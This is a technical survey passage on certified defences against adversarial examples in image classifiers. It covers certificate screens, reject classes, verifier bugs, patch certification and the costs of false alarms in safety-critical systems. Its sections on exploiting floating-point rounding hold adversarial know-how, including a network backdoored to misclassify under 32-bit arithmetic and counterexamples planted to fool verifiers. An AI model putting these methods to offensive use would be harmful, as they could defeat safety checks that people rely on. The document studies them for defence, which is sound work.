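The value of a certificate-based detector depends on how many clean images it accepts, since a detector that flagged every image would also have no misses. It can flag a clean image because a decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget, or because the verifier's bound is too loose to prove that none does. A tighter verifier removes only the false alarms caused by loose bounds. To remove the others, designers have to retrain the network so that its boundaries lie further from the images, or settle for a smaller budget.

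Attacks help separate the two causes, since a successful attack on a clean image proves that a boundary is close. If no attack succeeds and no certificate exists, either cause is possible. The table applies this to the networks that Wong and Kolter tested, using their PGD results. One task was to recognise human activities from phone sensors. All budgets are in the L∞ norm, and the last three columns are shares of all test inputs.

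| Data, training and budget | Clean error | Robust error bound | Correct but uncertified | Attack succeeded | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.1 | 1.07% | 100% | 98.93% | 80.61% | 18.32% |
| MNIST, for proofs, 0.1 | 1.80% | 5.82% | 4.02% | 2.31% | 1.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, for proofs, 0.1 | 21.73% | 34.53% | 12.80% | 9.90% | 2.90% |
| Phone sensors, for proofs, 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.90% | 14.10% | 13.72% | 0.38% |
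| House numbers (SVHN), for proofs, 0.01 | 20.38% | 40.67% | 20.29% | 13.36% | 6.93% |

The robust error bound includes every image that is misclassified or has no certificate. For the MNIST network trained for proofs, the bound is 5.82% and the clean error is 1.80%, so the remaining 4.02% of images are correctly classified but flagged. The screen may also flag some of the misclassified images, so its total false-alarm rate is between 4.02% and 5.82%.

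With the ordinary MNIST network, the screen would flag every correctly classified image. Even an exact verifier would have to flag more than four in five of them, because PGD fooled the network on 80.61% of the images after it had classified them correctly. The largest budget Wong and Kolter could certify for an image was typically around 0.007 for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the one trained for proofs.

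On MNIST, the feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 3.98%, almost the same as the certificate's 4.02%. The detector's detection rate applies only to fixed attacks, whereas the certificate's guarantee also covers adaptive attacks within its perturbation limit. But the networks and attacks differ too much to compare the results directly. Wong and Kolter's network misclassifies about three times as many clean images. Its certificate covers L∞ changes of up to 0.1, but even the CW-L∞ attack in Xu and colleagues' tests made changes averaging 0.25, so the certificate gives no guarantee against many of the attacks that feature squeezing caught.

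The similar alarm rates show that a screen with a guarantee need not raise more false alarms than a statistical detector, at least for small changes to simple images. But on the photographed house numbers, the screen flags a fifth of all images even though the network classifies them correctly, with a perturbation budget of only 0.01.

### Checking half the radius

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that checking a radius of ε/2 can be enough to defend against changes of up to ε. This is the converse of Tramèr's construction of a classifier from a detector. The guarantee applies to any clean image x for which the network predicts the correct class on every image within ε/2 of x.

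Suppose the detector accepts an image only if the prediction is constant within ε/2 of it.

1. If x arrives unaltered, the prediction is correct and constant within ε/2, so the detector accepts it.
2. If an attacker sends an image x′ within ε of x, the midpoint (x + x′)/2 lies within ε/2 of both.
3. The network is robust at x, so it predicts the correct class at the midpoint.
4. If the detector accepts x′, the network predicts the same class at x′ as at the midpoint.
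5. The prediction for x′ is therefore correct whenever the detector accepts it.

An incomplete verifier may fail at step 1 and flag x even though the network is robust at x, but the remaining steps require only that the verifier be sound.

The two-neuron network used earlier, with the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, illustrates the benefit and the drawback of the smaller radius. The attacker's L∞ budget is 0.6. The correct class is the one with a positive margin, and the verifier is exact.

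| Input | Margin | Check at radius 0.3 | Check at radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), clean | 1 | Accepted | Flagged |
| (0.4, 0.4), made from (1, 1) | −0.2 | Flagged | Flagged |
| (0.6, 0.6), clean | 0.2 | Flagged | Flagged |
| (0, 0), made from (0.6, 0.6) | −1 | Accepted | Flagged |

At radius 0.6, the check flags the clean input (1, 1) because (0.4, 0.4) lies within that radius and has a negative margin. At radius 0.3, the smallest margin around (1, 1) is 0.4, so the check accepts it. The check still flags (0.4, 0.4) at this radius because (0.7, 0.7) has a positive margin and lies exactly 0.3 away.

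The last two rows show an attack that only the full-radius check catches. The network classifies (0.6, 0.6) correctly but not robustly at radius 0.3, so the half-radius guarantee does not cover this input. An attacker can move it to (0, 0), where the prediction is wrong but constant within a radius of 0.3, so the half-radius check accepts it.

A check of radius r therefore catches every misclassification caused by changing a correctly classified image by up to r. If the network is also robust at r on the original image, the check catches those caused by changes of up to 2r. Wong and Kolter's MNIST screen, which has a radius of 0.1, catches all misclassifications caused by changes of up to 0.1 to correctly classified images. For at least 94.18% of the test images, it also catches those caused by changes of up to 0.2, but the operator cannot tell from a received image whether the original was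 one of these.

Screening can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. The screen accepts a prediction only when it has a certificate, so its accuracy falls to the classifier's certified accuracy. One network in the 2026 verification competition classified 57.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. A screen using this network would resist changes of up to 16/255 on that 35.49% of images, but it would flag more than a third of the network's correct predictions on clean images.

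### Networks that learn to reject

Designers can also train the network itself to reject attacked images. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter add a reject class to the usual outputs and train the network so that any change within the budget leads either to the correct class or to rejection.

Let z_y be the score of the correct class, z_a the score of the reject class and z_k the score of a wrong class. The network is safe on an image if

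max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) > 0

for every wrong class k and every change within the budget. This is easier to achieve than an ordinary certificate, because the correct class may lose to the reject class at some points. Training uses interval bounds on this condition, along with the usual loss on clean images.

Once trained, the network needs only one ordinary run per image and no verifier, but this gives the operator no proof about that image. The guarantee is the share of test images for which no change within the budget can produce an accepted wrong answer.

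*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to several reject classes. The benefit is illustrated by an example in which clean data clusters around 0 on a line and adversarial data, two thirds of the total, clusters around −10 and 10. A simple linear detector with one reject class can reject only one side, so its error rate is at least about 34%. With two reject classes it can reject both sides, and the error rate falls below 10%.

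In practice, training often made several reject classes respond to the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, a small network with ten reject classes did worse than one with a single reject class, until Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for classes that were seldom used. The table gives their results for larger CIFAR-10 networks, with bounds computed by interval propagation.

| L∞ budget | Reject classes | Clean error | Robust error bound |
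|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | None | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | One | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 16/255 | None | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | 66.25% | 64.57% |

At 8/255, adding one reject class lowers the bound but raises the clean error, each by about five percentage points. At 16/255, it lowers both. Better training has since removed much of the advantage of a reject class. The 2026 competition network, which has no reject class, has a bound of 64.51% at 8/255 and a clean error of 42.81%.

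In the last row of the table, the bound is lower than the clean error because rejecting a clean image counts as an error in the clean column but as a success in the bound. This can't happen for a network without a reject class. A clean image lies within its own perturbation budget, so a network that misclassifies it also fails the robustness test. At least 1.68% of the test images must therefore count as safe in the bound even though the network rejects them unaltered.

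This also affects the 37% that Tramèr gives for the certified detector with one reject class at 8/255. That figure comes from the bound of 63.63%, but his definition of a robust detector counts rejecting a clean image as a failure, so the detector's accuracy under that definition may be lower. A classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, used with the half-radius check, meets his definition and reaches 39% at 8/255.

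The verifier's looseness also affects these networks. Adding a layer that takes the highest score among several reject classes merges them into one without changing any decision. In a small example with 400 inputs, Baharlouei and colleagues found that interval propagation failed to verify 13 inputs for a network with two separate reject classes and 21 for an equivalent network with the extra layer.

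They also checked their larger CIFAR-10 network with β-CROWN, which lowered the bound at 8/255 from 61.45% to 57.55% without retraining. That result needs caution because they report a PGD success rate of 60.29% for a network trained by the same method with a nearly identical clean error of 56.44%. A sound bound cannot be lower than the error an attack achieves on the same network, so either the two networks differ considerably, the figures count rejections differently, or one figure is wrong. On smaller networks, β-CROWN improved the verified accuracy by only one to two percentage points.

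### Building the certificate into the network

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, compute the score of the reject class from a certificate instead of letting the network learn it. Their method uses a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each rival class i, a limit on how much the margin over that class can change per unit of distance. The reject score is

z_reject = max(zᵢ + εKᵢ) over all rival classes i

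If the predicted class scores higher than the reject score, no change of length ε can bring any margin down to zero. The truck from the first section had scores of 4.0 for truck, 2.5 for car and 0.5 for ship. Suppose both constants are 4. For an L2 budget of 0.3, the reject score is 2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7, so the network outputs "truck". For a budget of 0.5, the reject score is 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5, so the network rejects the image.

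The constants hold for every input, so the designer computes them once, after training. During training, the reject class is never the correct answer, so the network incurs a loss on every image it cannot certify. This loss pushes the constants down.

Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust at ε if any two images within ε of each other get the same class, unless the network rejects at least one of them. To achieve this, it is enough to accept an image only when its class is certified to stay the same within a radius of ε/2. If the network accepted two images within ε of each other and gave them different classes, their midpoint would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible.

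The table compares this approach with other methods on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14. BCP, a method from 2020, computes a separate Lipschitz constant around each image. The dual method is a later version of Wong and Kolter's, adapted to larger networks. The times cover the entire test set of 10,000 images on a graphics card.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct but uncertified | Time |
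|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globally robust network | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 14.4% | 5.8 seconds |
| Dual method | 60.1% | 50.9% | 9.2% | 42 minutes |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | 9.9% | 10.2 hours |

The globally robust network flags more correct predictions than the other methods, but it also makes more correct predictions overall. It correctly classifies and certifies 58.4% of clean images, more than either of the other deterministic methods. A low number of false alarms is therefore no advantage if the network classifies fewer images correctly.

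PGD succeeded on 7.8 of the 18.6 percentage points of correct but uncertified images. Part of the remaining 10.8 points comes from the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues multiply the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch a change, but the layers may not all stretch the same change by their maximum amounts. A search for the steepest change found a rate about 70% as high as their limit. Using that rate would raise certified accuracy to about 64%, so a perfect estimate of the global constant could recover at most about six points.

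### The cost of checking every input

Certifying a globally robust network's prediction takes almost no extra computation beyond the prediction itself. Tobler and colleagues built a certifier for such networks and proved its code correct with a program verifier. On a laptop, it checks the scores for one image in about 8 milliseconds, including reading the input and printing the result, regardless of the network's size. It certified 95.74% of MNIST test images against perturbations of L2 norm up to 0.3, and attacks showed that no sound certifier could have exceeded 97.46% on that network.

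Verifiers that split the problem into cases are too slow for most live systems, but an operator can stop them at any time and flag the image if the proof is unfinished. A shorter time limit produces more false alarms but no misses.

Randomised smoothing also takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 56.08% with 2,000 runs per image. The best deterministic result they cite is 41.2%, from the network LipNeXt-2B. Deterministic methods need only one run per image.

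One proposed check for smoothed classifiers takes less computation than the full smoothing certificate. It adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires running the full certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabeled images. An attack can flip the prediction only on images that the certificate rejects, so the threshold is set to a value at which the faster check seldom approves those images.

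An attacker can also try to make the cheap check approve more often. The smoothing formula limits how far this can go. To keep the rate of wrongful approvals below 5% under attack, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the calibration must bring the rate on clean images down to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%

For a radius of 0.75, the limit drops to about 0.08%. Calibration would need at least 1,200 images to establish a rate that low, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used no more than 500. They report no result for the basic version of the method at that radius.

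At a radius of 0.14, the quick check accepted 56.11% of predictions and the full certificate accepted 70.06%. The quick check needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those were only for choosing the label. Running the full certificate on just the predictions that the quick check rejected brought the total accepted to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The additional 2.29 percentage points over the full certificate alone are predictions that it would have rejected.

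The saving weakens the guarantee against misses. Like the conformal bounds on false alarms, the 5% limit holds only on average, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter could target a class or kind of image with a higher miss rate.

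## How a certificate can mislead

A system can give a wrong answer despite a certificate for two reasons. The verifier may have made an error, in which case an adversarial example exists inside the certified set, and finding it refutes the proof. Or the attacker may have made a change that the certificate does not cover, such as a larger perturbation or a sticker. The proof is then still correct, and only the wrong answer reveals the problem.

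### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network that actually runs usually stores each number in 32 bits and rounds after every operation. In this format, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2. Suppose a network computes a margin as

m = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5

In exact arithmetic m is 0.5, so a verifier can prove that the prediction stands. A 32-bit program that evaluates m from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gets −0.5, which changes the prediction. A 64-bit program gets 0.5, and so does a 32-bit program that subtracts 2²⁴ before it adds 1.

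Trained networks seldom add numbers of such different sizes, so rounding usually matters only where the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such places deliberately. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used the complete verifier MIPVerify. For each image they took three steps:

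1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They used the verifier to find the image within the budget that had the smallest margin.
3. Over 1,000 rounds, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values and kept those that lowered the margin in the running network.

The test covered 32 images from each collection and five programs that differ only in how they compute convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found a misclassified image within the budget, although MIPVerify had certified that none existed. Every program failed at least once, and the worst was the one using Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, which failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

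Looser bounds gave some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its lower bound on the margin drops below zero well before rounding matters. This protection is accidental, though, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was wrong.

Rounding errors are harder to exploit against a screen that certifies incoming images. The attacker's image must lie within the perturbation budget of a correctly classified original, and the verifier must miss that original. With errors this small, the verifier can miss it only if the margin at the original is almost zero, which should be rare among ordinary clean images.

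An attacker who supplies the network can do far more. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity took an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained for provable robustness and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. They used the results to make the network output wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of additions, and on a graphics processor it was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

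The three researchers ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on these networks. Every verifier missed both the backdoor that reacts to precision and the best hidden of the three that react to order. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs but not a working attack. Running the verifier in higher precision would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

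### Rounding outwards

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, it would place 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. This range contains both the exact margin and the one the 32-bit program computes. The lower bound is negative, so the verifier would issue no certificate.

However, outward rounding is reliable only if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the network. A verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32 bits never has to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2. If the network starts from 2²⁴ instead, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is outside those bounds. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* concludes that practical soundness probably requires strong assumptions about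 the computing environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

Jia and Rinard therefore want the developers of every sound verifier to state which implementations its results apply to. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding to the grid removes any numerical error. They reject the simpler idea of proving robustness for a budget of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network can magnify a rounding error to any size.

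*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes another approach, which is to verify the code, usually C, that implements the network. The common exchange formats for networks omit too many details of the computation for this, so someone has to write the implementation first.

### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. These are hard to notice when a verifier reports a proof and no attack succeeds, because nobody knows whether the property holds. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a competition benchmark of vision transformers, but the organisers later found those proofs unsound.

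In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers. They picked random points near the edge of the budget and trained networks to misclassify those points by a small margin. They also used adversarial training to make the same networks robust elsewhere. They kept a planted counterexample only if both AutoAttack and a long PGD search (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps) failed to find it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

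α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each claimed false proofs for 10 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in networks with average pooling, which replaces small windows of values by their means. Both tools used the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the step from one window to the next always equals the window's width. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed false proofs for 19 of the 20 counterexamples in vision transformers and 10 of the 18 in networks with the tanh activation function. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

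The pooling error also exposes a weakness in cross-checking. Two verifiers that agree may share the same faulty code, so agreement is stronger evidence when the tools have separate code bases. Another quick check is to run the network on sampled inputs and confirm that the outputs lie within the verifier's bounds, as the tool ACT does. A single output well outside them proves that the bounds are wrong.

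The verification competition has also included planted counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues note that every property in the 2025 set was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. On the 2026 set, Ladner and colleagues recorded eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. These penalties may not be for false proofs, because the organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples. The new tool Agate received 955 penalties across the competition, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

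Not every tool in the competition aims for proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. NNV and n2v include a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. An answer that isn't refuted earns the same points however the tool reached it, so a buyer should ask which mode produced a result.

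### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists needs its own certificate, which some verifiers write as a proof tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree that records each case split and, for each final case, a list of multipliers proving that it contains no counterexample.

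The two-neuron network from earlier sections has a simple proof of this kind. At a budget of 0.4, both inputs are at least 0.6, and the verifier has to rule out a margin of 0 or less:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 1. Multiplying x₂ ≥ 0.6 by 2 gives a margin of at least 0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.6 gives at least 0.2 again.

A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that this is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees itself. Marabou's built-in checker only partly meets these conditions because it too uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes.

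*PICID* (2025) identifies only a handful of verifiers that produce such proofs, and one checker that researchers have formally proved correct. That checker does not support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Researchers have also started to prove parts of the verifiers correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input set. *TorchLean* (2026) defines each network once in the proof language Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check bounds on it, which removes the risk of verifying a faulty copy of the network.

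A checked proof rules out errors in the verifier's reasoning. But if the proof is about exact arithmetic, the deployed network can still behave differently because of rounding.

### Larger changes

Even a perfect verifier gives no protection against changes beyond its budget, and a larger change can get past a screen more easily than a smaller one. In the earlier half-radius example, the two-neuron network misclassifies both (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0). The screen flags the first, which lies near a boundary, but accepts the second with a valid certificate for the wrong class.

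Norm budgets are a poor fit for stickers and rotations. An L∞ budget large enough to include either would also allow changes that destroy the whole picture. Certifying robustness to stickers or rotations therefore requires perturbation sets of a different shape.

### Certified detection of stickers

An adversarial patch is an area of limited size, such as a sticker on a road sign, in which the attacker may choose every pixel. A detector can use a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It runs the network on the received image and on each masked copy, and flags the image if any two predictions differ.

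Suppose the network classifies a clean image correctly, both unmasked and under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch.

1. One of the masks covers the whole patch.
2. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network gives the correct label.
3. If the patch has changed the prediction on the unmasked image, the two predictions differ and the detector raises an alarm.

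The argument holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the masks. *PatchCensor* (2021) certifies detection by exhaustive testing, and *ScaleCert* (2021) reduces computation by skipping masks that do not touch a suspicious region. *ScaleCert* also tolerates scattered disagreements, raising an alarm only if the masks over one region all lead to the same new label or if a majority vote contradicts the original prediction.

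*CrossCert* (2024) defines a clean image as certifiably detectable if every permitted patch that changes the prediction also triggers a warning. This guarantee applies to the clean image, but after an attack the operator sees only the patched one. If the clean image did not meet the condition, a patch may change the prediction without triggering a warning. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also evaluates images that already carry a successful patch, and measures how often a defence both restores the correct label and certifies it.

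*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) measures false alarms with the false alert ratio, the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger a warning. It pairs this with the false silent ratio, the share of misclassified clean images that trigger no warning. Both measures also work for norm-based screens, such as the Fashion-MNIST screen of Tobler and colleagues, which has a false alert ratio of 10.8% and a false silent ratio of 37.6%.

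The alarm rate of a masking detector depends heavily on whether the network can still recognise a partly covered image. Results for a related defence, *PatchCleanser* (2021), give a rough upper limit on this rate. PatchCleanser is designed to recover the correct label instead of raising an alarm, and it certifies an image if the network classifies it correctly under every choice of one or two masks. An image that passes this test will almost always pass the detector's easier single-mask test.

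| Images and network | Patch size | Certified by PatchCleanser | Implied false alarms of a masking detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, vision transformer | 2% of pixels | 96.4% | At most about 4% |
| Traffic signs, wide convolutional network | 2.4% | 53.5% | At most about 47% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 60.0% | At most about 40% |

ImageNette consists of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. The traffic-sign figures come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), which trains the networks on masked images. Without that training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs, because the networks misclassified many masked copies. The improved defence takes 666 runs per image, one for each way to choose one or two of 36 masks, while a detector with the same masks would need 37 runs.

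### Rotations, camera movements and scenes

A rotation or camera movement has only one or two parameters, but it affects every pixel. One way to certify robustness to it is to find the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, then verify the network on the box of all images within these limits. A proof for the box is valid for the real movement because the box contains every image the movement produces. But the box also contains images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real view.

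The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, uses such boxes for indoor scenes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At that scale, certifying one image for rotations of up to one degree either way would take 4,000 proofs.

Changes with no simple formula require a learned model. Another benchmark connects a generative network, which produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, to the classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks every output the generator can produce within a given range. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. A third benchmark connects a generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Two of the generator's inputs represent changes in the surroundings.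 The combined network has only four inputs, which makes it much easier to verify than a network that takes thousands of free pixels.

These proofs cover only the inputs that the generator can produce. A model of fog or snow could be connected in the same way, but the certificate would cover only the fog or snow that the model can produce, and nobody can prove that real weather stays within that set.

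### Whether detectors do better outside the set

A statistical detector has no fixed limit on the size of a change, so it may catch changes that a certificate does not cover. The best evidence comes from MNIST, where feature squeezing caught fixed attacks with larger changes than Wong and Kolter's certificate covers. The design of the 1-bit filter gives a reason to expect this result.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Sharma and Chen got past feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 by making fixed attacks stronger, so a detector can also get worse as changes grow. Tests with small changes spread over an image don't support any claim about stickers. For example, a 3 × 3 median filter restores an altered pixel only if most of its neighbours are intact, and a pixel in the middle of a sticker has no intact neighbours. Unfamiliar scenes can cause false alarms, and GeoLID raised many on satellite images.

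### Running a detector beside a certificate

An operator can run both safeguards and flag any image that fails either one. Inside the certified set, the combination keeps the certificate's guarantee against misses, however poor the detector is. Outside that set, it catches at least everything the detector would catch alone. The detector may also catch an attack that gets through because of an error in the verifier.

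The system must flag an image if either check flags it. Requiring both would cause fewer false alarms, but an attacker who evaded the detector would get through even inside the certified set.

The price is more false alarms. If the certificate flags a share a of clean images and the detector flags a share b, the combined rate lies between the larger of the two and a + b. If the two err independently, it is

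a + b − ab

For example, error rates of 4.02% and 3.98% give a combined rate between 4.02% and 8.00%, or 7.84% if the errors are independent. Images near a decision boundary may well cause errors in both safeguards, which would lower the combined rate.

The operator can control how many alarms the detector adds by calibrating it only on clean images that the certificate accepts. If the detector flags 1% of those, the system in this example flags 4.02% + 0.01 × 95.98%, or 4.98%, of all clean images. The system flags the same images whichever check runs first, so it can run the faster one first and skip the other for any image already flagged.

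A screen that checks both a norm-budget certificate and a patch certificate covers an attacker who uses either kind of change, but not one who adds a sticker and also slightly changes the rest of the image. The masking proof behind the patch certificate requires the pixels outside the patch to be unaltered.

The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* cannot miss an attack within its budget. The paper contrasts it with an earlier detector by Shumailov and colleagues, which can miss attacks but whose alarms are certified to be genuine. If both guarantees applied to the same network and set of attacks, an operator could combine them to separate confirmed attacks from images that merely lack a certificate.

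Outside the certified set, a certificate and feature squeezing may share a weakness. To obtain a certificate for a wrong label, an attacker has to move the image well past the decision boundary, where the wrong class scores highest by a large margin. Sharma and Chen used such margins to get past feature squeezing. One strong attack might defeat both safeguards, so an operator should test the combination against an attack designed for the pair rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

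## Why safety-critical work prefers one-sided guarantees

A screen that accepts only certified predictions will often flag more clean inputs than a statistical detector. Engineers who work on aircraft and similar systems have four reasons to accept the extra false alarms. A miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, and attackers look for the inputs on which a detector fails. Testing cannot show that failures are as rare as aviation requires, and aviation's software rules already require formal proofs to be sound. All four arguments have weak points, and regulators have not so far made formal proof compulsory for neural networks.

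### The price of one avoided miss

In the earlier example, 100 of a million images are adversarial, and the detector flags 5% of clean images and 85% of attacks. By comparison, a hypothetical certificate flags 20% of clean images but misses no attack within its budget.

| Safeguard | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 49,995 | 15 |
| Certificate | 199,980 | 0 |

The certificate avoids 15 misses but adds about 150,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each miss avoided. It is worth using if one miss does more harm than 10,000 false alarms. If a delivery drone's needless return costs €20, a miss would have to cost more than €200,000. A crash into a crowd would cost more than that, and a lost parcel far less.

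In general, the certificate is cheaper if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − π)(a_c − a_d) / (πm)

Here π is the share of images that are adversarial, a_c and a_d are the false-alarm rates of the certificate and the detector, and m is the detector's miss rate. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and how good the attacker is. The table fixes a_c at 20% and a_d at 5%.

| Share of adversarial images | Detector's miss rate | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
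|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 1,670 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15% | about 1,000,000 |

A miss rate of 15% is plausible only for fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker who gets 90% of images past the detector lowers the break-even point to a sixth of its value at 15%. Operators seldom know π or m in advance, so they can use the formula to estimate a range but not to make a decision.

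The comparison also allows the certificate four times as many false alarms as the detector. An operator who can handle 200,000 false alarms could instead lower the detector's threshold until it also flags 20% of clean images. The detector would then catch more of the fixed attacks, perhaps nearly all. The certificate would still be better mainly against adaptive attacks, because lowering the threshold puts no known limit on how many of those get through.

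Ordinary mistakes further weaken the case for a guarantee. The Fashion-MNIST screen of Tobler and colleagues accepted wrong predictions on 4.1% of clean images. At that rate, a million clean images would produce about 41,000 accepted mistakes without any attack, compared with the detector's 15 misses. Networks that can be certified also tend to make more mistakes on clean images. Each additional percentage point of error means 10,000 more wrong answers per million, although the screen will flag some of them. The guarantee is therefore worthwhile only where an attacker can do much more damage than an ordinary mistake. This is possible because an attacker can choose both the wrong label and the moment, for example by making a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign just as someone crosses the road.

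### When rejecting an input is itself dangerous

The argument based on how much harm each type of error causes assumes that a false alarm is only a nuisance. This is reasonable for a drone that can fly home, but an aircraft about to land cannot simply stop using its sensors.

Digital flight control handles about ten inputs per second, so a screen that flags 20% of clean inputs rejects two per second on average. After a single rejection, the system can repeat its last accepted answer. But even if rejections were independent of each other, five in a row would occur about nine times an hour, each time leaving the system without a fresh answer for half a second. In practice, successive camera images look alike, so if one lies too close to a decision boundary, the next probably does too, which would make the gaps longer.

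Many current designs fall back on a person. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps flight crews organise information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". A crew that gets no answer from such a system can decide without it.

The human fallback may disappear. In June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a new version of its guidance on artificial intelligence, which now also covers advanced automation. Ryan quotes the agency as expecting operations in which the human user is only remotely present or is absent. In such a system, a guarantee against misses is of little use unless the designers also provide a safe response to an alarm, such as switching to an independent sensor. If false alarms are dangerous too, the designers also need evidence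 that they are rare, which a sound verifier does not provide.

### Attackers, accidents and averages

Suppose a detector catches every attack during the day and none at night, and 1% of images are taken at night. For accidental faults that occur at random times, the miss rate is 1%. But an attacker who notices the weakness can attack only at night and succeed every time. The 1% average doesn't limit the harm, because the attacker controls the kind of image and the number of attempts. A certificate remains valid whatever the attacker chooses within the perturbation budget.

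But many systems face no attacker. For a sensor inside a sealed engine, the relevant changes are noise and wear, so an average over realistic disturbances may be the right measure. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer on one billionth of the inputs within the budget. Noise spread evenly over the budget would almost never produce one of these inputs, but a sound verifier must still refuse the certificate. The operator then has to accept a false alarm to exclude a very rare event.

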